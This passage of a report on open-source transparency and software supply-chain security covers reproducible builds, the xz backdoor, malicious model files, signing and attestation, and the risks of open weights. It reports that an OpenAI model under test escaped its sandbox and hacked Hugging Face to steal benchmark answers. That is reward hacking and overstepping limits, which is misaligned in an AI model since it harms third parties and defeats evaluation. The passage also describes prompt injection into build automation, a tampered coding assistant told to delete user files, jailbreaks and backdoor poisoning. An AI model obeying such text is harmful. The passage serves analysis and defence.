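The most common penalties were closing the pull request and banning the user, and some projects banned fully autonomous agents. These rules save less time than they might, because a maintainer often has to read a contribution to tell that it is worthless. Disclosure rules also depend on contributors' honesty. Only 31.3% of the policies covered issues, bug reports or security, even though machine-written reports are a large part of the overload.

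AI can also help with triage. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier processed 2.2 million posts, more than any team of volunteers could read. Only about 1% contained an obvious security term such as "vulnerability", but the classifier marked 14% as security-related. Its false-alarm rate of about 13% is acceptable in a tool that moves likely security problems to the top of a maintainer's list, but not in one that closes issues by itself. The small, specially trained classifier also outperformed the general-purpose language models in the study, though those were much weaker than current ones.

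Software could also group duplicate reports. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that people might report the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. This would spare maintainers from reading repeated reports of the same flaw, but they would still have to fix it. Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects have no known patch.

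## Reproducible and signed releases

Nobody outside X can confirm that its feed runs the code on GitHub. A similar doubt applies to most software and AI models, because people usually review one thing and run another. There are three separate questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

- Is this file the one the developer published? A hash or a digital signature can show that it is.
- Did the developer build it from the published source? Someone can build it again and compare the results.
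- Does the service run it? Outsiders can't see the operator's servers, so they need evidence from the hardware.

### One small program

Suppose a developer called Ana writes an open-source program that removes patients' names from medical notes. A clinic downloads the finished program from a site that hosts copies of software and wants to know whether anyone has altered it.

Ana can publish the file's hash. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the clinic hashes its download and gets the same 64 characters as Ana, it has the same file. But an attacker who broke into Ana's website could replace both the program and the hash.

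A signature is harder to fake because Ana computes it from the hash with a private key that only she has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key. The clinic still has to get Ana's real public key, and Ana has to keep the private one safe.

The signature doesn't show what Ana put in the file. The clinic can read her source code, but it runs a compiled program, a translation into machine instructions that few people can read. Ana could have added something while compiling it, or malware on her laptop could have done so without her knowledge.

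The remedy is a reproducible build. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy. The clinic, or someone it trusts, compiles Ana's source and checks that the hash matches.

The first attempt would probably fail. If the program records the date on which Ana compiled it, a copy compiled on Tuesday has a different hash from Monday's, although both do exactly the same thing. Ana can fix this by recording the date of her last change to the source instead. A single difference of this kind is enough to prevent a match. Levsen names timestamps and folder names as the usual causes, and *Reproducible Builds in Language Package Managers* (2026) adds several others, such as language settings and parallel steps that finish in a different order each time.

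Large projects have nevertheless made their builds reproducible. The Go programming language team removed ten sources of variation from its tools, and an outside developer has since rebuilt more than 2,672 versions and matched every one. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, has thousands of packages by different authors. Levsen reported in May 2026 that rebuilding had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in its next release. That month, Debian began blocking new packages that fail this rebuild test, with exceptions on request (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*).

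A reproducible program can still be a bad one, since any security flaw in Ana's published source will also be in every faithful copy. And none of these checks help a clinic that sends its notes to Ana's web service, because the clinic can't tell which program her server is running.

### How the xz backdoor got past review

The xz backdoor of 2024 is the best-known case of a release that differed from the reviewed code. Xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to it, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and then released two versions with a backdoor. On affected machines, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

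Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Reviewers had little reason to be suspicious, since testing a compression program requires odd and damaged files, and nobody can read such files by eye. The line that activated the code was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download and compile, so someone could have reviewed every change in the repository without seeing it.

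Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor because SSH logins on his test system were slow. In Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he writes that SSH was using too much processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, few distributions had included the backdoored versions outside test releases.

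Access to the source made Freund's investigation much easier, but he wasn't reviewing xz and doesn't describe himself as a security researcher. He started looking because the backdoor caused a half-second delay, and he might never have looked without it.

Checking the signature on the xz release would not have revealed the backdoor because, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the attacker clearly had access to the signing key. A reproducible build from the release archive would not have helped either, since it would have reproduced the backdoor. Freund noted that people who built xz from the repository avoided it, so comparing a build from the archive with one from the repository would have exposed at least a difference. Someone would still have had to investigate that difference, because release archives often contain harmless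 files that the repository lacks.

### Attacks on the release path of AI tools

Attackers have since targeted the systems that turn accepted code into a release, including those for AI tools. In July 2025, an attacker used an overly permissive access token to insert a change into Amazon Q's coding extension, which Amazon then released. The change instructed the AI assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. A mistake in the attacker's code stopped it from running, and Amazon withdrew the version. Checking the extension's origin would not have revealed the malicious change, because the release did come from Amazon.

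In March 2026, attackers with stolen credentials uploaded two malicious versions of the Python package for LiteLLM, the AI gateway. These versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed them. They did not match the code in LiteLLM's public repository, so an automatic comparison could have caught them. As with xz, they were discovered through a side effect. The malware was so badly written that it made a developer's computer run out of memory.

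JFrog (2026), which sells tools for managing software packages, describes a similar attack, called s1ngularity, on Nx, a popular tool for building programs. One of the project's automated processes treated text in a stranger's pull request as a command, and its token had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used these two mistakes to steal the project's publishing credentials. Eight malicious packages leaked 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets.

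Credentials for publishing AI models are easy to find. JFrog searched public packages for secrets that developers had accidentally left in and found 524 access tokens for Hugging Face, of which 454 (87%) still worked. Depending on its permissions, such a token could let a stranger replace a company's model under the company's name.

### Model files that run code

Opening a model file should be as safe as opening a photograph, but a file in the common pickle format can run code when it is opened. Pickle, Python's standard way of saving complicated objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless model file with a malicious version that also contains a command to delete the computer's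 files.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. It stores only the weights and no executable code, so a user can test a model without the risk that loading the file will let an attacker take over their computer. The format can't remove a backdoor from the weights themselves.

Model repositories have been slow to move away from pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered models only in that format. Repositories with pickle files were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. That total overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors version. The remaining 400 million or so came from repositories without one.

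PyTorch, the main software for building models, now limits pickle files by default to a short list of approved functions. This precaution is sensible but blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would block. One library, Flair, turns the restriction off so that its models will load. Hugging Face's scanner also flags a Flair model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and the team had to read the library's code to establish that the model was harmless, which very few users will do.

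Scanners can also miss malicious models. They look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use a function that isn't on the list or call a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions a legitimate model would need, and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test, some of which were artificial, and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A user whose harmless model won't load will be tempted to turn the tool off.

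Estimates of how many malicious models are on Hugging Face depend on what counts as malicious. JFrog detected 495 in 2025, when people uploaded 1.4 million new models, or roughly one for every 2,800 uploads. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models by April 2025, more than 100 times as many. Protect AI flags any file that can run code, whatever its purpose, which would include many models like Flair's. Both companies sell protection against bad models, but JFrog's number is the better estimate of how many malicious models attackers have uploaded, while Protect AI's is closer to the number that a cautious user should avoid opening.

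Neither count measures harm. JFrog found that one campaign published about 80,000 malicious packages for JavaScript developers without directly harming anyone who installed them, while the eight packages in the s1ngularity attack did serious damage.

### Signing models and listing their parts

A signed model would at least let users check who published it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a free OpenSSF tool that can sign models of any size and format. Large models come as many separate files. The tool hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes, called a manifest, so verification fails if even one file is swapped.

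Developers can sign a model with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an existing online identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. A company that monitors the log could find the entry if a thief signed a model in its name.

Adoption so far is highest among companies that control their own catalogues. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is also adopting the standard. These are useful starts, but most people get open models from Hugging Face, where users can't treat a missing signature as a warning until signing is normal.

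People also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's software automatically checks the hashes of files it downloads, which catches damaged ones, but users have to install and run a separate tool to verify the signature. Many will presumably skip this.

A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. For an AI model, it would name the training datasets, any earlier model the developer started from, and the software libraries, ideally with a hash for each. In December 2023, LAION withdrew its image datasets because they contained links to child abuse material. If every model had come with a bill of materials, companies could have searched for the ones trained on LAION-5B instead of relying on developers' memories and papers.

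The need is growing quickly. JFrog's median customer brought in 509 new software packages in 2025, up from 231 the year before, and Hugging Face traffic on JFrog's platform grew almost thirteenfold. In 2021 the White House moved to require bills of materials for software that the US government buys. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets, but these help only if developers fill them in. Mozilla's review of open releases suggests that outsiders could rarely complete the training data fields themselves.

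### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Model hubs are an obvious target for anyone who wants to tamper with many models at once. In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, one such hub, though for a different purpose.

OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack with their safeguards switched off. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the system under test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks. *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* (Selane, 2026) reports that the system combined several vulnerabilities, including one that was previously unknown.

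Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted five days later that the model was its own. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the two ways the intruder got in and how it then moved between internal systems.

Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. The best model in the original ExploitGym results from May had succeeded at 157 of the 898 tasks.

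iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that safeguards on commercial models hindered the investigators, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A company using AI to investigate an attack has to give it the attacker's commands, which a hosted model may refuse to read.

The attack also strengthens the case for signatures. An intruder who could change files on a hub could replace both a model and its hash, and users who compared the two would find that they matched. The replacement would fail a signature check, as long as the developer kept the private key somewhere other than the hub.

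### Why the same model gives different answers

A user with the right weights can't reliably check a hosted service by comparing its answer to a question with a local copy's answer, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one partly at random. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, but the answers still vary.

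The underlying reason is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If 1e20 stands for 1 followed by twenty zeros, then on an ordinary computer:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect such a large number, so the computer rounds it away. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. A language model performs billions of additions for every token. The rounding errors are usually far smaller than in this example, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

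Even with random sampling turned off, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced this mainly to the way servers handle several users' requests together in a batch. The software groups its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, so one person's answer depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had commonly blamed the chips, which do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The paper showed that this explanation was mostly wrong, because the same chip given the same calculation a thousand times produced the same result each time.

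To measure the effect, the company asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. An honest service would therefore fail a word-for-word comparison more than nine times out of ten.

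Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the key calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. But the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, which the company reduced to 42.

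That is a slowdown of about 62%. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported reducing it to about 34% on average in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, though the tests differed, so the comparison is rough. LMSYS recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging, and at first it didn't support a common design for very large models (mixture-of-experts) or models spread across more than two chips.

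Few companies will accept a third more delay on every request for auditors' benefit, but they could use the repeatable mode when someone reports a flaw. If a transcription program invents a sentence in 2% of attempts, a maintainer with the same recording, random seed, software and type of chip could then reproduce the fault on the first try. A service could also offer the mode to auditors on request, though a dishonest operator could send those requests to a different model.

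### Rebuilding a fully open model

Training is harder to repeat exactly than answering a question, because each step starts from the previous step's result and small differences build up over weeks. LMSYS produced two identical runs of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, on a model with 8 billion weights. But training a large model from scratch involves thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way.

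The developers of OLMo and Apertus publish the data, the code and a series of intermediate versions, so outsiders can at least try to reproduce the models. The main obstacle is money, because hardly anyone will spend millions of dollars just to check a developer's work. The Allen Institute for AI estimated that its 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. The Swiss team behind Apertus estimated about 90 days on 4,096 chips for its 70-billion-weight model, which would cost nearly $18 million at the same price.

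Even a perfect attempt to rebuild a model would probably produce different weights, so it is more useful to check whether the new model behaves like the old one. Researchers tested this on Pythia, an earlier family of fully open models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, by training small versions 45 more times from different random starting points. Most of the runs developed similarly, but a few went wrong. A mismatch in behavior between a model and its rebuilt copy is therefore suspicious but not conclusive.

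Intermediate versions of a model let researchers run experiments with much less compute. EleutherAI took versions of its Pythia models from late in training and repeated the rest of the training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The new models showed less gender bias on standard tests. This is stronger evidence than auditors can get by counting words in a dataset, because the experiment changed the data and kept everything else the same.

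Outsiders have also learned things that the developers didn't set out to show. A team led by Jacob Springer at Carnegie Mellon University compared intermediate versions of a small OLMo model, which would have been impossible if only the final weights had been released. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

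If training were exactly repeatable, auditors could also use intermediate versions for spot checks. Suppose the developer of a model like OLMo 3 saved 1,000 evenly spaced versions. An auditor could pick ten of the intervals between them at random, repeat only those parts of the training on the published data, and check that the weights matched. This would cost about $27,500, instead of $2.75 million for the full run.

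Suppose the developer had added 250 poisoned documents, enough to plant a simple backdoor, and left them out of the published data. Ten checks would have a 94% chance of hitting at least one if the documents were in 250 different gaps (1 − 0.75¹⁰), but only a 1% chance if they were all in the same gap. Exact repeatability is essential because ordinary variation between runs would otherwise hide the effect of one extra document.

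### Proving which model a service runs

The most promising way to check a hosted service is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes what others need to verify its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. The operator can have it include the model's weights.
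3. A user's device sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't send an old answer.
4. The device checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published release. It sends the user's request only if they match.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes its server software in a public log, and phones only send data to servers running software in that log. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that let other companies do something similar.

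Attestation depends on the other two checks. A signed hash from a server is useful to users only if they know which program has that hash, and they can connect the program to readable source code only if someone can rebuild it from that code.

The chips also offer limited protection against their owners. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and forge the evidence of what software a server is running. Chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and is mainly worried about hackers, but it is a serious weakness for users who distrust the company that houses the servers.

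The hashes cover only what the hardware measures. If an operator leaves the system prompt or the settings out of that measurement, it could change them afterwards and still prove that it runs the published program.

Attestation may be most useful for closed models, because a hash doesn't reveal the weights. An auditor could examine a model at the developer's offices and publish its hash with the findings. Users could then check that the service runs the model the auditor tested, not a cheaper or less careful version. Each time the developer updated the model, the hash would change and the audit would no longer apply.

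## What publication gives to attackers

Many developers want to keep their weights private, partly to protect their business and partly because attackers can also download anything published for auditors. How much an attacker gains depends on what the developer publishes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, including that an army should lose nothing if the enemy captured its cipher system. Only the key, a short secret the army can easily change, has to stay hidden. Many people inevitably learn how a widely used system works, and replacing the system takes far longer than replacing a key. A public design also attracts criticism from people who want it fixed. Modern internet encryption follows Kerckhoffs's rule, with public algorithms and secret keys.

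The principle applies well to application code too. The AI gateway LiteLLM was unsafe because it lacked a permission check, and keeping its code secret would not have fixed that. Attackers can also probe a running server without reading its code.

In cryptography, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This principle applies less well to rules that people want to evade. Someone who knows a spam filter's cutoff can write messages that score just below it. For such rules, the closest equivalent to a key is a small secret that the operator can change often, such as which benefit claims it will pick for random checks.

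The principle gives little guidance about the weights of a capable model, because it is about systems that guard something. Someone who downloads a model to help with a cyberattack wants to use it rather than break into it, and the weights are all they need.

### Weights can't be recalled

Users of a program with a security flaw generally want the fix, but the people most likely to misuse a published model's dangerous ability want to keep it. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't delete other people's copies. LAION had the same problem when it withdrew its image datasets and could only urge people to clean their copies.

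To prevent misuse, a company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. When someone runs the model on their own computer, they can leave out the filters, and the company can't monitor their use or cut off their access. Only the trained refusals remain, and further training can remove those. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that the model will refuse nothing.

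Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The UK AI Security Institute later found the filtered model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.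 Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### The race after a fix

Publishing a security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new code, notice that the new version checks the length of an input, and send an overlong input to servers still running the old version. This is harder with closed software, but attackers can still compare the compiled programs.

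The danger depends on how quickly attackers work and how quickly operators update. Suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw, and half of those still vulnerable install the fix every three days. After t days, the number still vulnerable is:

10,000 × 0.5^(t/3)

If attackers need six days to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), 2,500 servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 7,900 servers are still vulnerable.

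Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start, because the project can share the fix with the organisations that distribute the software before publishing it. But the more organisations know, the more likely a leak becomes. By the many-eyes formula, if 50 organisations each independently have a 2% chance of leaking the fix, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

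PHP, an open-source programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. In 2024, its first outside security audit in years led a developer to early signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. If a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid.

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains why nobody fixed it then. There was no known way to use the flaw to take over a server, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

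In July 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported that a flaw in PHP let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and Wiz did so on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

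Calif said it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. If so, skilled attackers could have found the same flaw. Three independent reports in two weeks also suggest that it would not have stayed hidden much longer.

PHP's developers spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes for this flaw and a related one, which together became known as PHP2Shell. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began circulating online. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its working attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP announced a release for the next day and said it might publish even earlier if more details came out (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming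 Tomorrow (October 21)*).

Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, published versions that already contained the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the fix in advance. The foundation accused Chainguard of letting attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

Many organisations acted before the release. European and British cybersecurity agencies advised taking systems offline, and hundreds of websites went offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down some supporting services, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026), and Japanese banks also went offline.

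PHP published the fixes at 14:00 UTC that day, but some attackers had already started. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the public leak. In *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), CrowdSec counted 1,187 IP addresses sending attacks in the first five days. Its system had blocked 17 of them before the official descriptions of the flaws appeared.

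Very few of the early attempts seem to have worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites experts who said that most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, but there was still no sign of mass exploitation. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had by then recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. He had set up the servers to make the attack easy, so his results proved that it was possible but not that it would work on ordinary websites.

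Reports of break-ins followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Dream that a suspected Chinese attacker had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 and wrote an exploit specific to that product, but needed a second flaw to take full control. Many people had feared an indiscriminate attack, whereas this operation was careful and aimed at selected targets.

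The repair also didn't cover PHP versions older than 8.2, which are no longer supported, so their users have to upgrade instead of installing a small fix. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) reported an unsupported version. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed another seven critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete.

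*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass exploitation doesn't show that it had, or that it hadn't, because the difficulty of the attack and the rush to update probably both helped prevent it. Taking sites offline looks excessive in hindsight, but on 21 October nobody knew how soon someone would write a reliable exploit. Trail of Bits has since built one that it says works on ordinary servers, and has kept it private.

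Closing PHP's source code would not have been a good solution. Outsiders needed the code to find the flaw, which had been there for more than a decade. In 2024 the developers already knew about the flaw and needed secrecy only while they prepared the fix. Kerckhoffs's principle allows short-lived secrets like this one, but it got out before the fix was ready.

### How attackers use AI models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies host.

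This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it doesn't show how many attacks depend on them. The NCSC mentioned open models and resold access together, so some of the rise may come from closed models. It also said that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

The attack on the firewalls also used both types. Dream found that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's Claude Code. It is unclear from Greig's report how much each one contributed.

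Some open-weight models need little manipulation before they comply with malicious requests. In September 2025, the US institute CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The gap partly reflects DeepSeek's choices, since it could have trained the model to refuse more often. But anyone determined to misuse the weights could have undone that training too.

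Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The group broke the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive testing. A few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic then closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers. A company whose model weights are on an attacker's computer has no account to close and may never learn of the attack. A closed model can still be misused, but its developer has a chance to notice the misuse and stop it.

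### The added-risk argument

Defenders of open models reply that a list of harmful uses isn't enough to justify restricting publication. Kapoor and co-authors argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the proper test is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools. If a criminal can write an equally convincing scam email with a search engine or a closed chatbot, an open model adds little risk.

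They propose assessing each threat in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper applies these steps to two threats. It finds a low added risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches. It finds a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made them easy to produce and good defences were lacking. These results support judging each use separately instead of treating all open models as equally safe or dangerous.

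The conclusion about software flaws is out of date, since models are much better at finding and exploiting them than they were in 2024. The added risk also depends on the attacker. In the July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 fell well short of the most capable American models at attacking a simulated network, so it would add little for someone who could already use the best closed models without restriction. But an attacker whose account a closed developer had shut down might gain a great deal from it.

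Comparing each release only with what is already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose ten open models come out, and each raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% over the one before. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰). The comparison should therefore also include a world in which developers had withheld the earlier models.

Another reason for caution is that a developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. The developer has to estimate the risk before release, but people may later build tools that get more out of the model and make it more useful to attackers. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can still restrict it.

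Capable models also help defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that NCSC head Richard Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in one month. Open weights can be especially useful in an emergency, as investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found when commercial models' safeguards hindered their work.

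However, an attacker only has to find a flaw, while defenders also have to get it fixed. The same model may therefore help defenders more than attackers in a well-staffed project such as Firefox, but help attackers more in a project whose only maintainer works on it at weekends.

Withholding a model gives defenders more time, though perhaps not much. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, about five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched. Anthropic tried to use such a lead with Project Glasswing, but most of the flaws the project reported still had no known patch by early November. A delay of a few months does little to protect software that takes longer to repair.

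### Partial release

Developers can also publish only part of a system, or give some people more access than others. Each approach preserves different benefits of outside scrutiny.

| Measure | Scrutiny it keeps | Scrutiny it loses | What attackers still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of weights | Early tests, then full inspection | Full inspection until the last stage | Everything at the last stage |
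| Vetted access | Detailed tests by approved people | Tests by anyone the developer rejects | Whatever an approved user leaks or misuses |
| Code and evaluations without weights | Code review and criticism of the test methods | Repeating the tests privately, retraining the model or inspecting its internals | Knowledge of unfixed code flaws and of attacks that worked |
| Weights trained on filtered data | Full inspection of the published model | Tests of the unfiltered model | The abilities that survive filtering |

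OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, publishing four increasingly large versions between February and November 2019. At the final release, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far less capable than current models, so this result is weak evidence about the risk today, but staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before the largest version is published, which cannot be undone.

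The time is useful only if the developer might change its plans. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights even after the British and American institutes had reported that its safeguards failed.

Vetted access suits searches for security flaws because a few specialists find a large share of them. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, notes that Patch the Planet gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. PHP probably did not need this access, since Calif says it used only generally available models, but other projects may need it.

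Vetting auditors works less well for finding bias, because the developer may exclude its most determined critics. France's family-benefits agency would have been unlikely to pick La Quadrature du Net, the group now challenging it in court, to examine its risk score. A regulator or another independent body could choose the auditors instead.

If a developer publishes code and evaluations without weights, outsiders can fix ordinary software flaws and point out weak tests, but they can't check the results on their own copy of the model. The developer can partly make up for this by running tests that outsiders design, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, though outsiders then have to trust the reported results.

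The security case for withholding weights is much stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that ranks welfare claims, because only the first would help attackers break in. Publishing the welfare model may still expose personal data or help people cheat, but an agency should have to show that those risks are real before it refuses an audit for bias.

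## Laws that require, reward or restrict openness

The law partly determines whether a developer or agency can refuse an audit. Several laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. None of the laws below requires developers to publish their code or weights, and much of the required disclosure goes only to officials.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

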